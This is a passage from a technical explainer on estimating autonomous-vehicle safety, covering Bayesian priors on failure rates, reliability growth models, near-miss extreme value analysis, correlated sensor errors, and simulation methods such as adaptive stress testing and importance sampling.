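Infinitely many priors agree with these numbers. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the true rate is within a claimed limit p. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior allows just two failure rates. If the test produced no deaths, one of them is ε, with probability θ, and the other lies just above p, with probability 1 − θ. A good system then only just meets its goal and a bad one only just misses the claim, so the two are as hard to tell apart as the assessor's beliefs permit. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

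C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers (p = 1.09 per 100 million miles), and its engineers were aiming for a rate 100 times lower. If the assessor was already 90% sure that they had succeeded, the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, but this rises to 476 million if the assessor was only 10% sure. The formula gives the same mileage as RAND's when the assessor was about 50% sure.

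The reduction in required test miles comes almost entirely from the prior. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. A car as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without killing anyone. If the prior confidence is already 95%, the formula requires no road test.

The prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the journal version of the paper, suggests starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Simulation without failures could raise confidence that the new system is also free of such faults. The most promising basis for a strong prior is a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, such as one that brings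 the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

Even with a justified prior, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no reason to expect a lower rate.

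A single death sharply increases the distance needed. The worst prior now puts the good system's death rate at p_l instead of ε. Zhao and colleagues set p_l at one death per 10¹⁵ miles to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a highway. A system that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the bad alternative. By their formula, the assessor who began 90% sure would need about 1.6 billion miles with that one death, compared with 69 million with none. The larger figure depends strongly on p_l, which no road test could measure. If p_l were a thousand times higher, the distance would be about 920 million miles.

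**New versions and cities.** The journal version also considers a fleet that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new rate is no worse than the old one, the old miles count in full and the fleet needs no more. If the assessor is 99% sure, the fleet needs about 19 million new miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than if the assessor had ignored the old record and started with 90% confidence in the new version. This happens because the worst prior includes a case in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. A clean record for the old version makes this case more credible, so beyond some point, additional old miles increase the number of new miles required.

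**Dependence between tests.** The method is conservative about the prior but assumes that each mile is independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what happens if the assessor doubts that independence. They consider a safety monitor that allows or blocks the car's planned movements. As correct decisions accumulate, worst-case confidence in the monitor rises at first, but then falls towards zero. A long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy, as they might for a fleet tested through a dry summer.

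**Missing detail about failures.** A monitor can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. Suppose its log records one failure but not which kind. An assessor using a single overall failure rate may conclude that a modest number of further correct decisions will restore 95% confidence. Salako and Muhammad show that, when the two kinds are calculated separately, there may be no number large enough. The assessor's beliefs had left open the possibility that the monitor never makes one of these errors. Observing that error rules this out, and the worst remaining explanation is that the monitor is unreliable and its earlier successes were luck. The assessor can regain confidence given evidence that neither error rate can be zero, but in one of their examples this takes about a thousand times as many correct decisions as under the simpler calculation.

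### Projecting improvement forward

Developers repair faults as they find them, so a car's failure rate should fall as testing continues. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the intervals between past failures and extends it into the future. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the failure rate after t miles is

λ(t) = a·b·e^(−bt)

where a is the total number of failures expected if testing went on for ever, and b is the speed at which the faults come to light. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that early repairs remove the faults responsible for most failures and that later repairs achieve less. Its failure rate falls more slowly:

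λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + ct)

where λ₀ is the initial rate and c controls the decline. Both models assume that future repairs will continue the pattern of past ones.

Suppose a car begins with one failure per 1,000 miles and improves to one per 8,000 after a million miles of testing. Exponential and linear growth in the miles between failures both fit these two points. After another two million miles of testing, exponential growth would give one failure per 512,000 miles, and linear growth would give one per 22,000.

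When there are plenty of failures, testers can check which model is forecasting well. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2019 with data from 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, which included 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. After each disengagement, they used eight growth models to predict the distance to the next one, then compared the predictions with what happened. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Adjusting each model for its past errors brought the forecasts closer together, and the best estimate was that Waymo's cars would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each disengagement at random within its month.

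A forecast like this helps a company plan its tests, but fewer disengagements do not necessarily mean safer driving. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch the road less closely, which makes them less likely to intervene when they should.

Testers cannot check the models this way for serious crashes, because even Waymo's fleet has had too few to show which curve fits. The most important forecast is for the software after its latest change, which is also where there is the least evidence. If that change made the car more dangerous, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure, which might be tens of millions of miles later.

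Repairs can also fail to solve the problem, as Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones showed. A growth model would have treated that recall as another reduction in the failure rate. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues warned that these models are especially problematic for highly reliable software, and that even a model with a good record on a particular system can occasionally be seriously wrong.

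### Reading crash risk from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and testers can measure how close each one came to a crash. They often use *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. A car travelling at 30 km/h towards a child standing 12 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. The smallest value during an encounter shows how close the two came to colliding, and zero means they collided.

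*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset. Engineers can use it to estimate how often the smallest time to collision will reach zero, even if it never has. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first such model for traffic.

The usual procedure reverses the sign of the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous, and keeps only the encounters beyond some threshold. If the threshold is a time to collision of d seconds, let y be the number of seconds by which an encounter goes below it. For a sufficiently strict threshold, the theory says that y approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

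P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how spread out the near misses are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out. A crash happens when y reaches d, so the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying R by the number of near misses in a year gives the expected number of crashes that year. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|. If this is less than d, the modeled probability of a crash is zero.

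Small changes in the shape have very large effects. Take a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds:

- With ξ = −0.20, R = (1 − 0.75)⁵ = 1 in 1,024.
- With ξ = −0.25, R = (1 − 0.9375)⁴ = 1 in 65,536.

At a junction with 10,000 near misses a year, the first shape predicts about ten crashes a year, the second predicts one every six or seven years, and ξ = −0.30 predicts that there will never be one.

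Real estimates of the shape vary much more than this. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the same hour of traffic at a junction in Leeds five times and obtained shapes from −0.42 to −0.04. Part of the variation comes from the threshold, which they chose by looking for where plots of the data became stable. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) avoids this subjective choice by fitting a related distribution to the most dangerous encounter from each block of time. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the threshold method more effective.

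#### Predictions against recorded crashes

Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with police records from five signalled junctions that had a total of 17 crashes in three years. They generated the near misses with a model of human driving trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% interval for the actual crash rate. At the junction with the most crashes, they predicted 4.25 a year and the police had recorded 2.67.

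This is a lenient test, because each junction had so few crashes. At one junction, which had three crashes in three years, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 a year would have counted as correct. When the researchers fitted the five hours together, only three of the five predictions fell within the interval. At one of the other two junctions, the fitted tail ended before it reached a collision, so the model predicted no crashes where two had occurred. The printed formula also scales R only by time and omits the number of near misses per hour, which should affect the annual number of crashes.

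The results also depended on where the near misses came from. With a standard rule-based traffic model, four of the five fits had shape parameters below −1, where the estimates are invalid, and the fifth predicted no crashes. Earlier studies got usable results from such a model after adjusting it to traffic at the junctions being studied, which Liu and colleagues deliberately did not do. Counting the learned model's simulated crashes directly worked even worse, giving 47,304 crashes a year for the junction that had 2.67.

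Estimating crashes from near misses can give far too high a figure where near misses are part of ordinary traffic. For *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) filmed nine junctions in Dhaka for two hours each. They found about 141,000 occasions on which a vehicle and a pedestrian passed through the same spot less than five seconds apart. Police had recorded 36 daytime crashes between vehicles and pedestrians at these junctions in five years, but with the standard formula for crash risk, the best-fitting model predicted 388,392.

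Anowar and colleagues then counted only the risk above a baseline level that people in Dhaka routinely take. Their preferred model now predicted 41 crashes, close to the 36 recorded, but the predictions of six alternatives ranged from 0 to 698. The baseline depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose, and they advise others to recalibrate it for each location. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

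Estimating crash rates from near misses assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. In Dhaka, pedestrians and drivers apparently pass close to each other on purpose and with some skill, so most close passes there are little help in estimating crash rates.

Researchers have also applied the method to encounters recorded by automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used such recordings to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. However, near misses may not reveal some failures of the driving system itself. Suppose a car brakes early for every pedestrian it detects, but fails to detect one in a million. Its record would contain hardly any near misses, and the fitted tail might stop well short of a collision. The data would contain no warning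 of the failure, because the car would not brake at all for a pedestrian it had not detected.

### Testing sensors separately

Perception errors of this kind are expensive to count. To know whether a detector missed a child, someone has to mark the child in the camera image. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a perception system is safe enough.

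Their lowest estimate starts from German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres. One image every 10 metres over that distance makes 25 billion images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of fatal errors is no higher than this requires three times as many images, even if the test produces no fatal errors. They multiply that number by ten because they expect the public to demand that machines be at least ten times safer than people, and by two because perception should account for no more than half of the remaining risk. The total is 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes each and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's 2019 GDP. Less favourable assumptions raise the number of images by a factor of about 15,000.

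Gottschalk and colleagues reject the cheaper option of labelling only the images that look dangerous, because fatal accidents involving driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a person would have considered harmless.

The redundancy argument would let testers use far less data. If a car has two separate perception channels, such as one using cameras and one using lidar, it misses the child only when both fail. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Testers could then establish a joint failure rate of one in 100 million by showing a rate of one in 10,000 for each channel.

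To see what happens without independence, let A equal 1 when the first channel fails and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for the second. The probability that both fail is the average of A × B, which equals the product of their separate averages plus their covariance. Each variable has variance p(1 − p), so a correlation of ρ makes the covariance ρp(1 − p). Therefore

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

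With p = 0.0001, the joint failure rate is 0.00000001 if the two channels fail independently. A correlation of 0.1 adds 0.00001, which makes joint failure about a thousand times as likely. When the first channel misses the child, the second then also misses about one time in ten, instead of one time in 10,000.

A parked car that hides a child from the camera may also hide the child from the lidar, so the two sensors' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated. This correlation greatly increases the amount of test data needed. The table uses the most favourable assumptions of Gottschalk and colleagues and their lowest labelling cost, about €0.78 per image.

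| What testers assume | Labelled images needed | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about separate channels; they test the whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels with independent errors | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Testers also have to show that the correlation is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Low correlation means joint failures are very rare, and to confirm this without further assumptions, testers need enough data that joint failures would show up if they were more common. The redundancy argument therefore reduces the data needed only if engineers have some other reason to believe the errors are nearly independent.

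#### How correlated the errors were

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations between pairs of small neural networks trained to classify handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method for setting their initial weights. With the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. With separate training images, it fell to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference.

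For letters, the correlation was 1.0 among the one-eighth of images on which the networks were most confident, meaning that when one network was confidently wrong, the other was too. Some of this correlation may come from mislabelled images, because both networks would be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

The researchers then tried training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes. A strong penalty for shared errors brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better. It left the correlation at around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point.

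Giving the networks different views reduced the correlation far more. In a test meant to imitate separate sensors, five networks each received a view of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.24 without special training. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the lowest correlations they observed would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

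These experiments show that separately trained networks can make many of the same mistakes, but they do not give a correlation to use for real cars. Cameras, lidar and radar differ physically in ways that five views of a digit do not, which could make their errors less correlated. But fog or an obstruction can affect several sensors at once, and the digit experiment has no equivalent. The networks also made errors on roughly 10% to 35% of images, and their correlation may not hold for detectors that fail once in 10,000.

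Correlated errors also affect the prior in conservative Bayesian inference when that prior relies on a backup system. Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that engineers may verify that the backup stops the car correctly in every situation they specify, but its failure rate on the road depends on which situations the main software gets into. An update to the learned software can therefore make an unchanged backup less effective, and an assessor who was 90% confident before the update would need new evidence to remain so.

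## Black-box testing in simulation

When a failure is too rare to observe on the road, testers can use a simulator to create situations that might cause it. They usually treat the driving system as a black box, run it in closed loop and record a score for each run, such as the smallest time to collision. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) gives two reasons for testing whole systems this way. Testing the components separately does not measure the risk of the whole system, and a manufacturer can let outsiders test its software without revealing how it works.

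Developers run such simulations to find failures and repair the faults behind them, while assessors run them to estimate how often the system will fail in operation. Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the software engineering terms for these, debug testing and acceptance testing. Developers can choose any scenario that seems likely to make the car crash, but assessors have to take account of the operational distribution.

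### From a description to a single test

Every simulated test begins as a description, such as "A pedestrian crosses a residential street in front of an approaching car". To turn it into a logical scenario, the tester chooses parameters and gives each a range. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used these ranges for a pedestrian at a marked crosswalk:

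| Parameter at the start | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's offset along the road | −1 m | 1 m |
| Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the crosswalk | 2 m | 6 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Car's distance from the crosswalk | 26.25 m | 43.75 m |
| Car's speed | 8.34 m/s | 13.96 m/s |

A concrete scenario takes one value from each range. The pedestrian might start 4 metres from the centre, walking at 1 m/s, with the car 35 metres away and travelling at 11 m/s. Ten values for each parameter would give 100,000 combinations. These cover only the starting positions and speeds. The pedestrian can then speed up, stop or turn back at any of up to 50 time steps.

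The description also leaves most of the street unspecified. In *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) group parameters into five layers: the road itself, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and weather and light. Koren and Kochenderfer vary only the moving objects. Setting their test at dusk would add parameters from the weather and light layer.

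A range of starting values does not show how often each value occurs in real traffic. Koren and Kochenderfer draw starting values uniformly, so a car well above the 25 mph speed limit is as common in their tests as one just below it. This is fine for finding failures, but an assessor who wants a failure rate has to draw the values according to frequencies measured in real traffic.

### Searching for failures

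Testing all the combinations would take too long, so testers use search methods that learn from each simulation where to look next. In *adaptive stress testing*, a neural network learns to control the surroundings in ways that make the car fail. Koren and Kochenderfer's version works as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a randomly chosen point within the ranges.
2. At each time step, the network decides what the surroundings do next, including how the pedestrian moves.
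3. The car under test reacts as it normally would. The simulator reports whether a collision has occurred and how likely the network's choice was.
4. The run ends with a collision or after 50 steps, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to earn a higher reward.
5. The process repeats over many runs, and the tester keeps the likeliest failure found.

The reward consists mainly of penalties. The network loses 100,000 points if a run ends without a collision, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. Because it loses fewer points when the car ends up closer to the pedestrian, it can improve even before it has caused its first collision. It also loses more points at each step the further its chosen action is from average behaviour, measured roughly in standard deviations. Once the network can cause collisions, it therefore scores higher by causing them with less unusual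 behaviour.

Developers want to find the most likely failure. Almost any car will hit a pedestrian who sprints into its path at the last moment, so a collision with someone walking normally is more useful to them. But the penalty only approximates likelihood. One action four standard deviations from average receives the same penalty as four actions that are each one standard deviation away, although under a normal distribution the four smaller deviations are together about 400 times as likely.

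An earlier version of the method needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate search for every starting point. The 2019 network needs only the starting conditions and its own previous actions, so one search covers the whole range of starting points. The method still requires the car to respond the same way whenever its surroundings behave the same way.

*Genetic search* is simpler and suits scenarios with few parameters. As Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, the tester runs a batch of concrete scenarios, scores each by a measure such as the smallest time to collision, and picks two of the most dangerous. A new scenario takes each parameter from one of these two. For example, combining a scenario that has a fast car and a distant child with one that has a slow car and a nearby child may produce a scenario with a fast car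 and a nearby child. The tester runs the new scenario, keeps the most dangerous scenarios and repeats these steps. The search often works, but it is not guaranteed to find the most dangerous scenario.

The new scenarios may also make a collision unavoidable. A car travelling at 14 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child appears 10 metres ahead and there is no room to steer, testers learn little about the software from the collision.

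### Why the number of failures is not a rate

Most of the 32 studies that Zhong and colleagues reviewed used searches designed to find more failures, more severe failures or the first failure. The number of crashes such a search finds depends on the search as well as the car, so comparing cars by that number can mislead. Running the search for twice as long may double the number without any change in the car's software.

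Many of the crashes may also be duplicates. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 scenarios generated by a tool called DoppelTest, of which 52 ended in crashes. Only four of these crashes were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the tested car drove.

Other crashes are not the car's fault. A manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by another tool, AV-Fuzzer, attributed 151 to the simulated road users. In one study, road users with random starting positions and constant speeds caused all 1,109 accidents. Li and colleagues call such results false rejections, because they count against a car that did nothing wrong. Zhong and colleagues, however, argue that a car safer than a human driver should also avoid accidents caused by others when it can. A tester who accepts their view would exclude only the crashes that no car could have avoided, and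 identifying those takes more work than assigning blame.

Passing many tests can be equally misleading. Li and colleagues describe a tested car that merges onto a main road where another car is approaching at the same speed. If the cars can collide only within 5 metres either side of the merging point, a collision requires their distances from that point to differ by no more than 10 metres. If the tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never reacts to the other one would pass 81% of the tests.

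Even a list of distinct, avoidable crashes does not give a rate, because the search chose how often to try each situation.

### The cost of plain random simulation

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random from the operational distribution and count the failures. Suppose the system fails in a fraction p of them and the tester runs N. Each run either fails or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, ε:

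ε = √((1 − p) / (Np))

Norden and colleagues solve this for the number of runs:

N = (1 − p) / (pε²)

If a failure occurs once in a million scenarios, estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes N = 0.999999 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or about 100 million runs. Those runs would produce 100 failures on average. Kalra and Paddock's road test needed almost the same number of deaths, 96, because their 20% margin of error at 95% confidence corresponds to a standard error of about 10%.

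If each scenario lasts ten seconds, 100 million of them amount to 32 years of driving. A thousand simulators running in real time could finish in 12 days, but the developer would have to repeat the test for every software update. Stopping early usually makes the car look too safe. With 100,000 runs, the tester would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

### Weighting dangerous scenarios by their true frequency

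*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then correcting for the excess. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester chooses scenario x. The residual risk θ does not change if each term in its definition is multiplied and divided by q(x):

θ = Σ I(x) · Op(x) = Σ I(x) · [Op(x) / q(x)] · q(x)

As before, I(x) marks the failures and Op(x) is the operational distribution. The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from the tester's distribution q(x), with each failure weighted by w(x) = Op(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the tester runs N scenarios, adds up the weights of those that failed, and divides by N. If a failed scenario is a thousand times as common in the test as in real driving, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

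Suppose one scenario in 10,000 involves a child at dusk, and the system fails in 1% of these and nowhere else. The true rate is then one in a million. The tester devotes half of 20,000 runs to such scenarios and draws the other half from everything else:

| Kind of scenario | Share of real driving | Share of test runs | Weight per failure | Runs | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child at dusk | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 10,000 | 100 |
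| Everything else | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 10,000 | 0 |

The weights of the 100 failures add up to 0.02, and dividing by the 20,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million runs of plain simulation. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be one in 200.

### When the search misses a failure region

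The formula is right on average only if every scenario in which the system could fail has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the system also fails in half of all encounters with an overturned lorry, and such encounters make up one scenario in 100,000. They add five failures per million scenarios, so the true rate is six in a million. A tester who had never thought of overturned lorries and simulated only children at dusk would still estimate one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% or less. The standard error would not reflect the missed failures, because the tester calculates it from the same runs.

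Keeping half of the runs for ordinary traffic satisfies the formula but helps little in practice. Those 10,000 runs have about a 5% chance of including a failure with a lorry. In the 95% of tests without one, the estimate would be about one in a million, a sixth of the true rate. A single lorry failure, with its weight of 2, would raise the estimate to about 100 in a million, far too high. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but hardly any single test gives a value close to the true rate.

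Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, search for failure regions systematically. They train a classifier on a first batch of simulations to separate dangerous scenarios from safe ones. They find the most likely scenario it marks as dangerous, exclude the region around it, and repeat until no dangerous region remains. The final test concentrates on these scenarios. To reach a relative error of 10%, it needed 43 times fewer runs than plain simulation, and over 600 times fewer in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. But if the first batch contains no overturned lorry, the classifier trained on it has no examples from which to learn that such scenarios are dangerous.

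To guard against this, they also test a method that deliberately enlarges the dangerous region and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The method assumes that if one scenario is dangerous, any scenario more extreme in every respect is dangerous too. Real driving software may not meet this assumption. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available autopilots and found that five could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one.

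### OpenPilot in 2019

Norden and colleagues applied these ideas to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system for highways made by Comma AI, which a human has to supervise. It was running on more than 4,500 vehicles at the time. The researchers had no connection with the company and describe their work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

OpenPilot drove a simulated car in CARLA on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other vehicles, which were controlled by a model of human drivers. The weather, starting positions and other drivers' behaviour varied from run to run, and each run lasted at most ten seconds. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

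To reach such rare events, the researchers used *multilevel splitting*, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a tester might start with 1,000 random simulations and keep the 100 with the smallest times to collision. The tester then makes slightly varied copies, consistent with the natural frequencies, until there are again 1,000 simulations, all at least as dangerous as the least dangerous of the 100 originals. Keeping the most dangerous tenth four times leads to events with a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

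In theory, the computation needed for splitting grows with the logarithm of the failure's rarity. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100 million would take roughly twice as much computation as estimating a rate of one in 10,000, whereas plain simulation would need 10,000 times as many runs. In the OpenPilot study, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten for the same number of runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain simulation did better.

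The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found, drew new scenarios from it, and weighted the results as in importance sampling. This method needed about a hundredth as many runs as plain simulation to produce equally precise estimates.

The estimated failure rate was one in 10,000 runs. Each run covers 200 metres (ten seconds at 20 m/s), so the rate is one failure in about 1,250 miles. The comparison value from plain simulation came from about 160,000 runs, which would contain only 16 failures at that rate. With so few failures, the true rate in the simulation could be anywhere from one in about 800 miles to one in about 2,200 miles.

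These figures don't measure how often OpenPilot crashes on real roads. Most cars that used it had radar, which the simulator could not model, and the real system also switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention. Norden and colleagues add that no search method can correct for unrealistic images or drivers.

The individual failures were probably more useful to the developer than the rate. Most involved direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the other car. Testing either component separately might have found nothing wrong.

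### Teaching the traffic when to attack

The OpenPilot runs involved six vehicles for ten seconds. Importance sampling becomes much harder on longer drives, because each run's weight is the product of the weights for all the manoeuvres the tester altered. If each altered manoeuvre raises the average squared weight by 1%, a thousand of them raise it about 21,000-fold. The estimate then depends on a few runs with very large weights.

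Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering as little as possible. Nearly all the simulated vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, and only selected ones make a dangerous move at selected moments. This can work because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. According to American figures they cite, 91.5% of traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

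The remaining problem was to teach the vehicles when to make such a move. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes traffic that learns this by *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves its choices through rewards. Almost every moment on a highway is harmless and gives the neural network no information about crashes, so the researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In an early experiment that simply rewarded crashes, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

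To estimate the crash rate, the researchers used a reward that penalises each crash in proportion to its weight. A crash that is common in natural traffic but rare in the test has a large weight, which makes the estimate unstable, so the vehicles learn to produce such crashes more often.

In a basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the car's crash rate to within 30%, while simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. At a four-armed German roundabout, the number of runs fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. When the researchers tested a different driving model on the highway without retraining the traffic, they still estimated its crash rate accurately, about a thousand times faster than with plain simulation.

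Without the weights, the test would have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. The car crashed in about one in 310 runs with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test, which was modest because the 234 million runs in natural traffic would contain only about 37 crashes.

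One variant of the method shows how a test can miss a failure region. When the vehicles learned only from traffic they generated themselves, crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had already run long simulations of natural traffic. A tester who used the method to avoid running those simulations could not have checked the result this way.

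Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average result matches simulated natural traffic. How well it matches real traffic depends on the data used to build the simulation. The highway data for the 2021 study came only from dry roads in daylight. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) reports that simulations of the university's urban test track use data from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. The researchers also tested a real car running the open-source Autoware system on two test tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic. This added real vehicle dynamics, but the other road users were still simulated.

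*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) mentions that dense reinforcement learning can also be used to actively expose failures. A developer who only wants to find failures can ignore the weights, but then won't get an estimate of the crash rate.

### Chosen scenarios against random miles

Developers often argue that scenario-based testing uses a limited budget better than random driving, real or simulated. Zhao and colleagues examined this claim in 2025 with a model adapted from software testing. They assume that the car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of scenarios drawn from the operational distribution. They also assume that if any test reveals the fault, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new one.

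After t random tests, the fault survives with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected residual risk is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, the tester divides the domain into n kinds of scenario and runs tᵢ tests of kind i, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected residual risk is then

q(1 − d₁)^t₁ · (1 − d₂)^t₂ · … · (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Some faults can show up anywhere, such as a detector that sometimes misses people in white coats. If all the tester's chosen scenarios have the same chance of revealing such a fault, scenario-based testing does better than random testing exactly when that chance is higher than in a random ordinary scenario. For example, a fault that causes a failure in one ordinary scenario in 10,000 has a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. If the chosen scenarios reveal it once in 1,000 runs, that chance falls to 37%. But a tester who concentrates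 on snowstorms, when few people wear white coats, may do worse than random driving.

In the other case, the fault occurs in only one kind of scenario. If the tester gives all n kinds an equal number of tests, scenario-based testing does better when the faulty kind makes up less than 1/n of real driving. When it makes up more, random testing does better. (The last sentence on this case in the paper names the wrong method as the winner, but the formulas favour random testing.) The table gives an example with 10,000 tests and 100 kinds of scenario:

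| | Fault with a child at dusk | Fault when following another car |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Failures within this kind of scenario | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures per million scenarios before testing | 1 | 200 |
| Chance that scenario-based testing finds the fault | 63% | 10% |
| Chance that random testing finds it | 1% | 86% |
| Expected failures per million after scenario-based testing | 0.37 | 181 |
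| Expected failures per million after random testing | 0.99 | 27 |

Scenario-based testing is much better at finding the fault involving the child, but random testing removes far more risk in the other example. A developer who split the budget between them would have a reasonable chance of finding either fault.

These examples prove that neither method is always better. They do not show which is better for a particular car, since it may have many faults that engineers only partly repair. The result also depends on how the tester allocates the 10,000 tests. A tester who already suspected a fault in the car-following software could give it more than 100 of them.

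### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects simulated mileage as proof of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (肖, 2026), he responded to American companies' claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He said such figures mean nothing unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration.

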